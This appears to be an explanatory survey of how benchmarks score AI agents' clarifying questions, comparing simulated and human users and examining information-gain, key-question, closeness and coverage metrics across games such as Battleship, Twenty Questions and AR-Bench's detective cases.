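In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. When the agent received the original instruction and asked nothing, it passed. Attempts with a conflicting reply scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other attempts in which the agent asked a question. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, because agents asked more often when a task was hard.

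An experiment with GPT-6 Astra gives better causal evidence. Li and colleagues made the model ask at least one question before acting, even when it had the complete original instruction. On 36 tasks that involved taking an action, such as booking or hiring, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass. In all five new failures, the simulated user added a requirement that wasn't in the instruction, and the model followed it. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few tasks, but the failures show how asking a question can lower a score.

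The answerer can reasonably invent a detail, since real people also have preferences they didn't mention at first. But the final check still uses the original task, so an agent can fail by doing what the user has just asked for.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest of these comparisons. The researchers, a different team from the one behind AR-Bench, used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The team replaced it with 451 people, who worked from the same instructions on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

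When people played the customer, the agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, and reached 77.8 per cent with some of them. Differences in how the customers wrote may explain the gap. People wrote short messages in 29 per cent of their turns, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return.

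That last habit matters most for a test of question-asking. If the customer volunteers everything in the first message, the agent has little left to ask, and a poor asker can score as well as a good one. Simulated users can also lower scores by inventing new facts that make a task impossible.

Using a more capable model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, general ability was a poor predictor of realism. They also cite Naous and colleagues (2025), who found that better assistants did not make better simulated users.

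When the team added a description of how real customers behave to GPT-5-mini's instructions, some features of its conversations became more lifelike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. That trial covered only 50 tasks. The people in the main study were also role-playing, and most were English speakers in the United States, so real customers might differ from the simulated ones in other ways.

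In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) worked with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so no single correction would fix the scores. The simulated customers were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

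### Limiting the damage

The most common precaution is to use the same answerer for every asker. Grand and colleagues used GPT-5 as the Spotter in all of their question-asking games, where it reasoned step by step and used programs to check the board. A fixed answerer makes comparisons fairer, but its tendencies still affect every score, and it may suit some askers better than others. For example, Gemma-4-31B is both the answerer and one of the six askers in *Re-Search*, and it may interpret its own phrasing unusually well.

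Repeated runs reduce the effect of an answerer's occasional mistakes. *Re-Search* plays three games for each paper, and the Battleship experiments play three on each board. But repetition can't correct a mistake the answerer makes every time. Two of the three models in MT-InfoSeek's comparison answered that a T-Rex is not a living thing, and they would probably have given the same answer if asked again. A different answerer is more likely to expose such an error. GPT-5-mini agreed with Qwen3-30B on 93 per cent of 545 questions, and GPT-5.4 agreed with it on 94 per cent. The disagreements showed which questions a person needed to judge.

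The scoring can also allow for mistakes. Grand and colleagues include a noise term that assumes one reply in ten is wrong. A board that conflicts with a reply becomes less likely but is not ruled out, so later replies can make it likely again. The right error rate depends on the answerer. Ten per cent suited their Spotter but is about nine times the rate at which Gemma confused yes with no in *Re-Search*, and assuming too high a rate leads to more questions than necessary. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating the rate separately for each Spotter.

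All of these methods require someone to check a sample of replies by hand, because the error rate is otherwise unknown. For simulated users, checking individual replies isn't enough, because a reply can be accurate but unlike anything a customer would say. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that people also complete a smaller set of the tasks, covering every subject and a range of difficulty. Researchers can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users.

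## Scoring questions by how much uncertainty they remove

With a reliable answerer in place, an examiner can score the questions themselves. The usual process score is expected information gain. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, credit the idea to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley on how much information an experiment provides. The score is the present entropy minus the average entropy after each possible reply:

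EIG(q) = H − Σₐ P(a) × H(a)

Here H is the present entropy, P(a) is the probability of reply a, and H(a) is the entropy that would remain after that reply.

With eight equally likely candidates, an even split gains

3 − (½ × 2 + ½ × 2) = 1 bit.

A guess at one candidate gains

3 − (⅛ × 0 + ⅞ × 2.81) = 0.54 bits.

There is a shortcut when the answerer is always right and every candidate has a definite reply. The expected gain then equals the uncertainty about the reply itself. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of a yes, that is

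h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. The examiner only has to know how likely a yes is. A question whose reply is already certain gains nothing, however relevant it sounds.

### Expected gain, realised gain and luck

Realised gain is the fall in entropy after the reply the asker actually received. It is easier to compute than expected gain, but it depends on luck. A guess at one of eight candidates has a realised gain of 3 bits if right and 0.19 if wrong, so a lucky guess scores three times as high as a question that splits the candidates in half, which gains 1 bit.

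Realised gain can be negative. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 90 per cent and ten others have 1 per cent each. If the asker asks whether the most likely candidate is correct and the answer is no, ten equally likely candidates remain, and the uncertainty rises from 0.8 bits to 3.3. That question still had the highest expected gain of any yes-or-no question (0.47 bits), so a fair score shouldn't penalise the asker for an unlikely answer.

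Gains also tend to shrink during a game because there is less left to find out. Huang and colleagues therefore divide a question's expected gain by the remaining entropy, which gives the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. A gain of 1 bit then scores one third when a question splits eight candidates evenly, but 1 when it separates the last two. At the start of a game with MT-InfoSeek's pool of 405 candidates, even a perfect yes-or-no question removes only about 12 per cent of the uncertainty. Normalised scores are therefore easiest to interpret when the questions come from the same stage of a game.

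### Allowing for wrong replies

A reply that may be wrong removes less uncertainty. In their Battleship study, Grand and colleagues assume that the answerer gives the wrong reply with probability e. The expected gain becomes

EIG = h(e + (1 − 2e)p) − h(e)

The first term is the uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the part that comes from the answerer's mistakes. At e = 0.1, a question that splits the candidates evenly gains 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, the most any yes-or-no question can gain at that error rate. Guessing one of eight candidates gains 0.25 bits, down from 0.54 with an answerer who makes no mistakes. At e = 0.5, the replies are random, so no question gains anything.

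The ceiling depends on e, so scores calculated with different error rates aren't comparable. At e = 0.06, for example, the ceiling would be 0.67 bits, and the same questions would all score higher.

### When the examiner can list the candidates

The calculation is simplest when there is a complete list of possibilities. In Guess My City, the 40-city game by Pedrozo and colleagues, the asker starts with 5.32 bits of uncertainty. One language model asks yes-or-no questions, a second replies, and a third, the pruner, deletes the cities that the reply rules out. If the asker asks whether the city is in Asia and the reply is no, the pruner deletes the Asian cities. Each question's score is the realised gain, which is log₂ of the number of cities before the reply minus log₂ of the number after it.

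Each asker played 120 games in each condition, three for every city, with a limit of 30 turns per game. In some games it saw the remaining cities before each question, and in others it had only the conversation. The Qwen models also played with and without reasoning (writing out their working before asking). Qwen3-8B was both the answerer and the pruner in every game.

| Asker | Sees the list | Reasoning | Games won | Average turns | Gain per turn (bits) | Total gain (bits) |
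|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | no | 100% | 9.3 | 0.64 | 5.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | no | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on language games | yes | no | 100% | 9.6 | 0.63 | 5.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on language games | no | no | 78% | 17.2 | 0.40 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | no | 77% | 16.0 | 0.42 | 4.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | yes | 100% | 8.9 | 0.65 | 5.32 |
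| Qwen3-8B | no | no | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | yes | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | no | 100% | 8.0 | 0.70 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | yes | 100% | 7.1 | 0.78 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | no | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | yes | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 | 5.11 |

Reasoning helped the Qwen models most when they couldn't see the list. They won more than 90 per cent of these games with reasoning and almost none without it. When Qwen3-30B could see the list, reasoning saved it only about one turn. Reasoning may therefore have partly made up for not seeing the list, by helping the model keep track of what earlier replies had ruled out. It wasn't essential for every model, since the Llama models won about 80 per cent of their games with neither reasoning nor the list. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are separate releases, so reasoning may not explain the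 whole gap between them, but Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern when reasoning is switched on and off. These are all small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

The gain per turn adds less to the table than it seems to. Any game that ends with one city left has gained exactly 5.32 bits, so the gain per turn in a won game is 5.32 divided by the number of turns. The total gain is more informative when the asker loses. Without reasoning or the list, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 bits but won only 8 per cent of its games. The pruner had usually narrowed the 40 cities to one or two, but the asker had no access to the list. If the reply confirms the country and the list has only one city there, the score counts all the remaining uncertainty as removed, even though the asker may still have every city in that country to choose from.

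Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models had considered but not asked, and calculated how much information each would have gained. Qwen3-30B, when it could see the list, considered about six questions a turn and chose the best of them 26 per cent of the time. The questions it asked gained 0.77 bits on average, compared with 1.40 for the best ones it had considered. No yes-or-no question has an expected gain above 1 bit. The average could reach 1.40 only because the calculation used the reply each question would have received, so the "best" question was often a narrow guess that happened to be right. A model that chose a question dividing the remaining possibilities evenly may have made the better decision.

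### When a program can answer the question

Battleship has far too many possible ship arrangements for the examiner to list, so Grand and colleagues sample boards that fit the squares already revealed. A language model then rewrites the question as a short Python program that takes a board and returns true or false. For "Does E7 have a part of a ship?", the program checks one square. The share of sampled boards for which the program returns true is the probability of a yes, p, which goes into the formula with e = 0.1. Before scoring the next question, the examiner multiplies the weight of each board by 0.9 if it agrees with the reply and by 0.1 if it doesn't.

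This method can score questions in ordinary language, but the score depends on the question's translation into a program. For "Is red close to green?", one program returned true only if the red and green ships touched side to side. Another reader might have counted ships two squares apart as close, which would change the probability of a yes and therefore the score.

The Captain can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots to sink all the ships. The 42 human players alternated roles over six games, producing 126 games on 18 boards. Question scores vary widely. One person's "Is orange vert?", meaning vertical, had an expected gain of 0.52 bits, close to the maximum, while another's "one in the bottom left corner?" had 0.12. Llama-4-Scout's "Is there a ship in row A?" had an expected gain of zero because the Captain already knew enough to be certain of the answer.

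| Captain | Expected gain per question (bits) | Share of the 0.531-bit ceiling | Questions that gained nothing | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 66% | 2.8% | 8.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 46% | 18.5% | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 56% | 14.6% | 14.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 89% | 0.2% | 8.0 |

Llama-4-Scout's questions gained slightly less than 0.25 bits on average, which is the gain from naming one of eight equally likely candidates at this error rate. The average was low partly because nearly one question in five gained nothing. People seldom asked such questions, but they also scored well below the ceiling, and GPT-5 outscored them. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

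The average information gained per question doesn't show how much an asker learns in total. People gained more from each question, but Llama-4-Scout asked almost twice as many, so it gathered more expected information per game, about 3.6 bits compared with 2.9. Which asker is better depends on how limited questions are, and a Captain also has to use the answers to choose good shots.

### When there is no list

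In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had models identify 858 everyday objects, one per game, without a list of candidates. The asker had 50 turns and could ask open questions such as "What material is it made of?", but not "What is the object?" Llama-3.3-70B found 39 per cent of the objects, GPT-4o 64 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 74 per cent, though these models are now out of date. Two of the researchers, playing 40 games each, found 96 per cent, and two volunteers found 89 per cent.

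The researchers estimated information gain in two ways. The first tracks beliefs about properties instead of objects. After each exchange, another language model, the interpreter, lists relevant concepts and scores each from −1 to 1. If the answerer says that the object is shiny and metallic, the interpreter might give "metal" 0.9, "steel" 0.7 and "aluminium" 0.6. A negative score for "plastic" becomes a positive one for "not plastic". The method then multiplies each concept's weight by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

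The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new beliefs, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

gain = Σ new(c) × log [new(c) / old(c)]

where the sum covers all the concepts c. With correctly updated probabilities, the average of this quantity over the possible replies equals the expected information gain. For a single reply the two can differ. If an asker's beliefs in two candidates swing from 90 and 10 per cent to 10 and 90, the divergence is 2.5 bits, although the asker is exactly as uncertain as before.

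The second method uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that knives are sharp and used for cutting. A program finds the concepts closest in meaning to the reply and keeps every object that ConceptNet links to at least one of them. The gain is log₂ of the number of objects before this step minus log₂ of the number after it. This method takes less computation and needs no interpreter, but it fails when ConceptNet lacks the relevant fact.

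Both estimates were higher in shorter games. An increase of one standard deviation in the first method's estimate went with games that were 43 per cent shorter, and the same increase in the second's went with games that were 19 per cent shorter. Hutson and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores track useful questioning, but part of the link may come from how the first method calculates its score. A concept that has never come up before starts with almost no weight. If it then takes a tenth of the total weight, it adds over thirty times as much to the score as an old concept that rises from 5 to 10 per cent. All the concepts are new at the start of a game, so a short game will tend to have a high average score even if its questions were ordinary.

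Changing how the model asks gives better evidence that the scores identify productive questions. By both estimates, open questions gained more information than yes-or-no questions, but only 6 per cent of Llama's questions were open. When the researchers made Llama ask only open questions until it was ready to guess, its success rate rose from 39 to 97 per cent. Some of that improvement may have come from the answerer, since free-text replies can reveal more than the asker requested.

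For Twenty Questions, MT-InfoSeek uses its hidden pool of 405 candidates in place of the missing list. After a game, a language model labels every candidate "yes", "no" or "pass" for each question. The candidates start out equally likely. After each reply, the examiner multiplies each candidate's probability by 0.98 if its label matches the reply, by 0.5 if its label is "pass" and by 0.02 otherwise, then rescales the results. As in Battleship, a wrong reply doesn't rule the target out.

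Huang and colleagues tested the normalised score against human judgement. They gave one annotator 200 pairs of questions, each pair written by two models for the same point in a game. The annotator saw the pool and the conversation so far, but not the target, the scores or the models' names, and chose the question they thought would narrow the possibilities more. They picked the higher-scoring question in 153 pairs (76.5 per cent), compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 86.5 per cent when the annotator was most confident.

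This supports the calculation more than the pool, because the annotator judged the questions against the same candidates. The pool may be the weaker part, since the second set of games has 200 hidden things and the surrogate pool has only 188 candidates. Unless some targets repeat, at least 12 are missing from the pool, and a question gets no credit for separating a missing target from similar candidates.

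### Looking only one reply ahead

The formula can give a necessary question a score of zero. In the earlier example, a lamp is on when its two switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, learning the position of one leaves the chance that the lamp is on at 50 per cent. The first question therefore scores zero bits and the second scores one. A count of worthless questions, like the one in the Battleship table, would include the first question, even though nobody could solve the problem without it.

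Grand and colleagues defend looking one step ahead on the grounds that nobody knows an efficient general method for planning over many questions, and that looking one step ahead works well in their game. This defence is reasonable for guessing games, where a good question usually rules something out at once. For problems like the lamp, the examiner can score the two questions together, which gives the pair 1 bit, or check directly whether the asker requested the facts it needed.

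### Whose probabilities count

An information gain is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *AFFORDANCE 20Q* that these probabilities can be badly misleading. In their game, the asker has to work out which of eight descriptions, such as being able to pierce things or sinking in water, fits a hidden object by asking about its material, shape, size and surface. They tested 15 language models and a program that always asks the question that reduces entropy most. The program estimates probabilities from ten typical objects for each description and answers once the probability of one description passes 90 per cent.

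If those probabilities had been right, the program would have been correct about nine times in ten when it stopped at that threshold. But it won 51.2 per cent of its games, compared with 45.9 per cent for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64.2 per cent for people. Jiang and colleagues found that the program often settled on the wrong description, and they conclude that narrowing the possibilities isn't enough. A series of questions can remove nearly all the measured uncertainty and still leave the wrong answer. The result also suggests that ten typical objects were a poor guide to the hidden one.

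The asker's beliefs may also differ from the examiner's. If a model has misread an earlier reply, its next question may score as worthless even though it is an excellent question given what the model believes. The low score then reflects the model's failure to update its beliefs correctly rather than a poor choice of question. Filbry and colleagues measured how well models update their beliefs in Twenty Questions and in an invented world of proteins with known probabilities. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal asker would.

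Their other results partly address the objection. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal asker in the simple version of the protein world, and its beliefs in Twenty Questions stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal asker in a harder version once it could run code. For models like these, the examiner's probabilities may be a fair substitute for the asker's own, at least where the task specifies the probabilities. A soft update, such as MT-InfoSeek's, limits the damage from a single error but can't correct a wrong list or starting assumption.

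### Facts that matter and facts that don't

A question can score many bits even if the asker didn't need the answer, because bits measure only how much uncertainty the answer removes. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to operate. If the examiner measures uncertainty about the patient's whole record, a question about an irrelevant old injury can score as well as one about the symptom that settles the decision. The Battleship score also counts uncertainty about the whole board, including details that wouldn't change the Captain's next shot.

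The examiner can avoid much of this by measuring uncertainty about the decision instead of the record, so that a question about the irrelevant injury scores nothing. Filbry and colleagues explain that the same approach works with measures of an experiment's value other than information. Grand and colleagues use such a measure when a Captain has to choose between asking and firing, comparing the present chance of a hit with the expected chance after a reply. But the examiner then has to assign a value to each outcome, which is easy for a hit on a ship and hard for a medical decision. It is also hard to value the effort, delay and risk of asking, which, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, differ between real questions.

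### Questions that nobody could answer

"Did anyone make one before 1850?" might split a list of household objects evenly and score nearly one bit, but few answerers would know the answer. Battleship questions can instead be easy to misread. Llama-4-Scout suggested asking whether row B had a ship that "spans more than two columns and starts in column 2 or further", and the formula selected this question with the maximum score of 0.53 bits. The calculation assumed the same 10 per cent error rate for this question as for one about a single square, although a person would be more likely to misread it.

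A higher error rate for harder questions would lower their scores, and a question the answerer could only guess at would score zero. The other remedy is to treat "I don't know" as a possible reply. In MT-InfoSeek, if every candidate has the label "pass", the reply doesn't depend on the target and the expected gain is zero. Guess My City has a similar safeguard, an instruction to the pruner to delete nothing when a reply is ambiguous. These safeguards work only if the labelling model and the answerer treat the same questions as unanswerable. MT-InfoSeek normally uses a version of Qwen3-30B to label the candidates, whichever model answered during the game, and Qwen3-30B was the model that gave a definite reply about Mount Rushmore.

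## Scoring questions against what had to be found out

Information gain measures how much uncertainty a question removes, even if that uncertainty is irrelevant to the problem. For other process scores, someone lists before the test what the asker has to find out to solve the problem, and the examiner then checks how much of the list the conversation covered. In the two-switch lamp example, the positions of both switches would be on the list, so the first question would earn credit even though its information gain is zero.

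### Key questions for a story

AR-Bench scores its detective cases and situation puzzles with such a list. After inventing the facts behind a situation puzzle, GPT-4o turns them into *key questions*, which together cover the whole explanation. If Q is the set of key questions for a puzzle and sₜ is the conversation up to round t, the score is

Score(Q, sₜ) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ f(sₜ, q)

where the sum covers every key question q, and f is 1 if the conversation answers q and 0 if it doesn't. A conversation that answers two out of five key questions scores 0.4. Llama-3.1-405B, the model that also plays the answerer, decides each value of f.

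Zhou and colleagues reported these scores in 2025 for five models, all since superseded, after 25 rounds of questions:

| Asker | Situation puzzles: key questions answered | Detective cases: key questions answered | Detective cases: murderer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 43.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.2% | 43.0% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 39.4% | 45.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.8% | 44.0% | 62% |
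| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 51.2% | 54% |

GPT-4o obtained the most information in both tasks, but only about half of what was on the lists. This share doesn't measure how close it was to a solution, because the key questions cover the full story, while a detective only has to work out which suspect had a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon. GPT-4o-mini answered just one percentage point more of the detective key questions than Llama-3.1-8B, yet it named the murderer twice as often. It may have made better use of similar information or found the few facts that mattered.

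A training experiment makes the detective score even harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that had raised the process score in earlier games. Afterwards it named the murderer in 62 per cent of cases, up from 31, but its key-question score fell from 43.0 to 34.8 per cent. They attribute the higher accuracy to improved active reasoning, but this is hard to reconcile with the model finding out less. It may instead have learned what sort of suspect GPT-4o tends to make guilty.

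Questions that only rule things out also get no credit under the list. In the puzzle about the dead man's letter, a sensible early question is whether he wrote it before he was declared dead. The reply is no, which rules out the most obvious explanation. The question would score points under information gain, but it may score none against the list because the key questions are based on what did happen.

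### What went wrong in the failed games

Zhou and colleagues also looked at what Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o did in the games the models failed. The table shows the share of each model's failures that contained each error. A single failure can contain both errors listed for a task.

| Task | Error | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective cases | Misjudged the murderer's timeline and asked about irrelevant periods | 10% | 31% |
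| Detective cases | Overlooked critical evidence | 61% | 15% |
| Situation puzzles | Overlooked critical evidence | 36% | 44% |
| Situation puzzles | Put invented details into the solution | 90% | 72% |
| Number game | Misunderstood the replies | 78% | 61% |
| Number game | Found a correct digit but not its place | 81% | 55% |

Several of these faults, such as inventing details or misreading a reply, lie in how the model handled information it already had rather than in its questions, so a list of key questions would not reveal them. Both models misread replies in well over half of their failed number games.

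The published conversations include weak questions too. In one failed detective case, GPT-4o asked a suspect, "Did you notice anything unusual or suspicious?" and the suspect said everything had seemed normal. In a case it solved, it asked a suspect whether she had touched or moved the brass candlestick, and she admitted she might have knocked against it during a heated discussion. GPT-4o also repeated itself in a puzzle about a man who watches his double being executed, asking whether the man had intended his twin to take the blame and then whether he had framed his twin. The key-question score handles repetition well because the second question can't earn credit for a fact the first had already established.

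### Two scores for the same guess

AR-Bench has no key questions for its number game. It scores each guess by how closely it resembles the secret:

closeness = (digits in the right place + ½ × correct digits in the wrong place) / 4

A guess of 1234 against a secret of 4271 therefore scores (1 + ½ × 2) / 4 = 0.5.

But a guess that looks nothing like the secret can be very informative. Suppose the asker opens with 5689, which shares no digit with 4271. Its closeness is 0, but the asker learns that the secret uses only the other six digits. That leaves 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 of the 5,040 possible codes, a gain of 3.81 bits. Opening with 1689 instead gives a higher closeness, 0.125, because one digit is correct but in the wrong place. Any of the four digits could be the correct one, it could belong in any of the three other places, and there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to fill the rest. That leaves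 4 × 3 × 120 = 1,440 codes, four times as many as after 5689, for a gain of only 1.81 bits.

| Result of the first guess | Closeness | Codes left | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct digits | 0 | 360 | 3.81 |
| One correct digit, in the wrong place | 0.125 | 1,440 | 1.81 |
| Two correct digits, both in the wrong place | 0.25 | 1,260 | 2.00 |
| One correct digit, in the right place | 0.25 | 480 | 3.39 |
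| Four correct digits, all in the wrong place | 0.5 | 9 | 9.13 |
| Three correct digits, all in the right place | 0.75 | 24 | 7.71 |

The differences in this table are due to luck, because every opening guess has the same expected gain, about 2.77 bits. Later in the game, guesses differ in expected gain, and the worse one can score higher on closeness. Suppose 1234 has three digits in the right place. Any of the four digits could be the wrong one and any of six could replace it, so 24 codes remain. A natural next guess is 1235, which keeps three of the digits. Its expected closeness is 0.59 and its expected gain is 1.46 bits, and the most likely reply leaves 15 codes. Another option is 1567, which can't be the secret because it keeps only one of the four digits. Its expected closeness is just 0.27, but it tests the first digit and three new ones together, so it gains 2.16 bits on average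 and never leaves more than nine codes.

Zhou and colleagues found that models often repeated guesses containing known errors instead of testing new possibilities. In one of GPT-4o's failed games, two guesses each scored 0.75 because three digits were in the right place, even though the model was making no progress.

Closeness scores can also mislead because blind guessing earns 25 per cent on average. Each digit of a random guess has a one-in-ten chance of being in the right place and a three-in-ten chance of belonging elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.0 per cent at round 5 and 28.6 per cent at round 25, which suggests that it learned almost nothing from the replies. When Zhou and colleagues trained it to prefer guesses that had raised the closeness score, it reached 48.0 per cent, but it found the secret number in only one of a hundred games, compared with none before.

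GPT-4o's closeness of 70.1 per cent after 25 rounds is a weak result, because the game is easy for a systematic player. GPT-4o found the number in only 35 per cent of games. If each solved game counts as 1, its failed games averaged about 0.54, roughly the score for two digits in the right place. In *The Worst Case Number of Questions in Generalized AB Game*, Jäger and Peczarski (2013) used a computer search to show that the best strategy never needs more than seven guesses, including the final correct one. Undergraduates in a small trial by Zhou and colleagues found every number.

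The number of remaining codes is a better measure of progress, and a short program can count them. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models on AR-Bench's tasks. They define progress as the rise in the probability that the asker assigns to the true answer. If the remaining candidates can be listed and are equally likely, this amounts to a fall in the logarithm of their number. 5689 is a better opening than 1689 by that measure.

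### Whether the information settles the answer

Final sufficiency is also based on the remaining possibilities, but measured at the end of a conversation. Huang and colleagues score it as 1 if every complete description of the situation that is still possible gives the same answer, and as 0 otherwise. The asker's own answer doesn't affect the score. In the animal game, a lucky guess of "turtle" while the penguin is still possible scores 0, and a wrong answer of "penguin" after all three replies scores 1.

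Huang and colleagues report sufficiency, which measures whether the asker could justify its answer, alongside *query coverage*, the share of a minimal sufficient set of facts that the asker asked about. Higher coverage doesn't always mean that the asker learned enough to answer. If the hidden animal is the shark, a single question about gills is enough to identify it, although it covers only one of the three facts in the set. If the animal is the turtle, asking about gills and eggs covers two of the three facts but doesn't identify it.

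MT-InfoSeek tests whether a model can name the missing facts in advance. The model picks up to four facts, and a program compares them with the minimal sufficient set. Exact-match scores were low (at most 0.4 at k = 2 and 0.2 at k = 3) and rose only modestly when Huang and colleagues told the models how many facts were missing, so the models mostly struggled to work out which facts mattered.

An exact match is a harsh standard, since a model that finds two out of three facts scores the same as one that finds none. Huang and colleagues therefore also report Jaccard similarity, the number of facts in both the correct set and the model's set divided by the number in either. If the correct facts are "worried" and "rich" and the model picks "worried" and "kind", the similarity is one third. These scores were also low when two or more facts were missing.

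In a conversation, a model doesn't have to name every needed fact at once, and it can still succeed after a poor first question. Huang and colleagues compared logic games in which the first question requested a needed fact with games in which only the second did. The two groups reached sufficiency at rates within 5 percentage points of each other for 12 of the 14 models and within 10 points for all 14. This shows that a model can recover from a poor first question, but because the comparison leaves out games in which the model missed twice, it doesn't establish that a poor first question does no harm.

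When one fact was missing, models that chose better questions in their first three turns were more likely to reach sufficiency (a correlation of 0.60 across models). When three were missing, that correlation disappeared (−0.05), but the quality of questions from the fourth turn onwards still correlated with reaching sufficiency at nearly 0.5. A test that scores only one question, as *QuestBench* does, would therefore be a poor measure of how well a model handles several missing facts.

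The models' written reasoning may partly explain why some recovered after missing on the first question. Those that had considered more needed facts relative to irrelevant ones before that question were more likely to pick a needed fact on the second turn. Remarking that information was missing had almost no association with success.

### The right questions in the wrong order

Some lists also have an order. MT-InfoSeek's medical task uses diagnostic pathways in which one finding determines what to ask next. One pathway for pelvic pain begins with how long the pain has lasted, because acute and chronic pain call for different examinations. Later steps include a pregnancy test and a laparoscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the abdomen with a camera.

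To calculate the order score, the program counts the fewest changes that would turn the asker's sequence of needed questions into the correct one. A change can insert, delete or replace a question, or swap two neighbours. The program divides this count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if the correct order is duration, pregnancy test, laparoscopy, and the asker asks about the pregnancy test first, duration second and laparoscopy last, one swap corrects the order and the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

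Models gave fewer correct recommendations when they asked in the wrong order, even when they eventually obtained every fact on the pathway. The difference was larger when more facts were missing and the menu contained more irrelevant questions. Across all conversations, coverage predicted accuracy best, and order generally came second, ahead of avoiding irrelevant questions.

This result is surprising because the same facts support the same recommendation in any order. Huang and colleagues conclude that the wrong order lowers accuracy. But they compared conversations in which models happened to ask in different orders, and a model that knows the pathway is likely both to follow it and to reach the right recommendation. To reduce the role of medical knowledge, they also ran an open-book version in which the models had all the pathways word for word. Accuracy rose substantially, though not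 to the maximum, and order still mattered. But the models still had to find the right pathway, and finding it would again help them both to ask in the right order and to reach the right recommendation. A more direct test would be to shuffle the questions and answers in a finished conversation and check whether the same model changes its recommendation.

The order score also treats the pathway as the only sensible route. A doctor might order a pregnancy test straight away because it is quick and the result could be urgent, but would lose marks for it.

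### Checklists made from exam questions

AskBench creates its lists from ordinary question-and-answer pairs. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) took 400 questions from four existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. For each question, a language model removed or blurred important details and wrote a checklist of them, called a *rubric*.

One original question asks for the likely diagnosis of a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, given his ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The asker sees only "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The rubric lists the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the ECG details.

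A second language model, Qwen3-30B, runs the conversation. It classifies each message from the asker as a question or a final answer, plays the user, and grades the final answer. As the user, it should reveal only what the asker requests. The asker normally has three turns and must answer by the last one. A rubric has 3.7 items on average, so the asker usually needs to request several things in one message.

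AskBench's *coverage* is the share of conversations in which the asker dealt with every rubric item before answering, which makes it stricter than MT-InfoSeek's measure of the same name. An asker that obtains three of the four facts about the man with chest pain gets no credit, whereas AR-Bench's formula would give it 0.75. AskBench separately counts the conversations in which the asker kept asking questions after it had dealt with every item.

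Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model since replaced by newer ones, answered 56.7 per cent of these questions correctly, with only 12.4 per cent coverage. GPT-4.1, also from 2025, had 49.5 per cent accuracy and 11.8 per cent coverage. Even if Gemini was right every time it completed the rubric, more than three-quarters of its correct answers came from conversations in which it hadn't. Neither model ever asked a superfluous question, but they deserve little credit for this because they so rarely asked the necessary ones.

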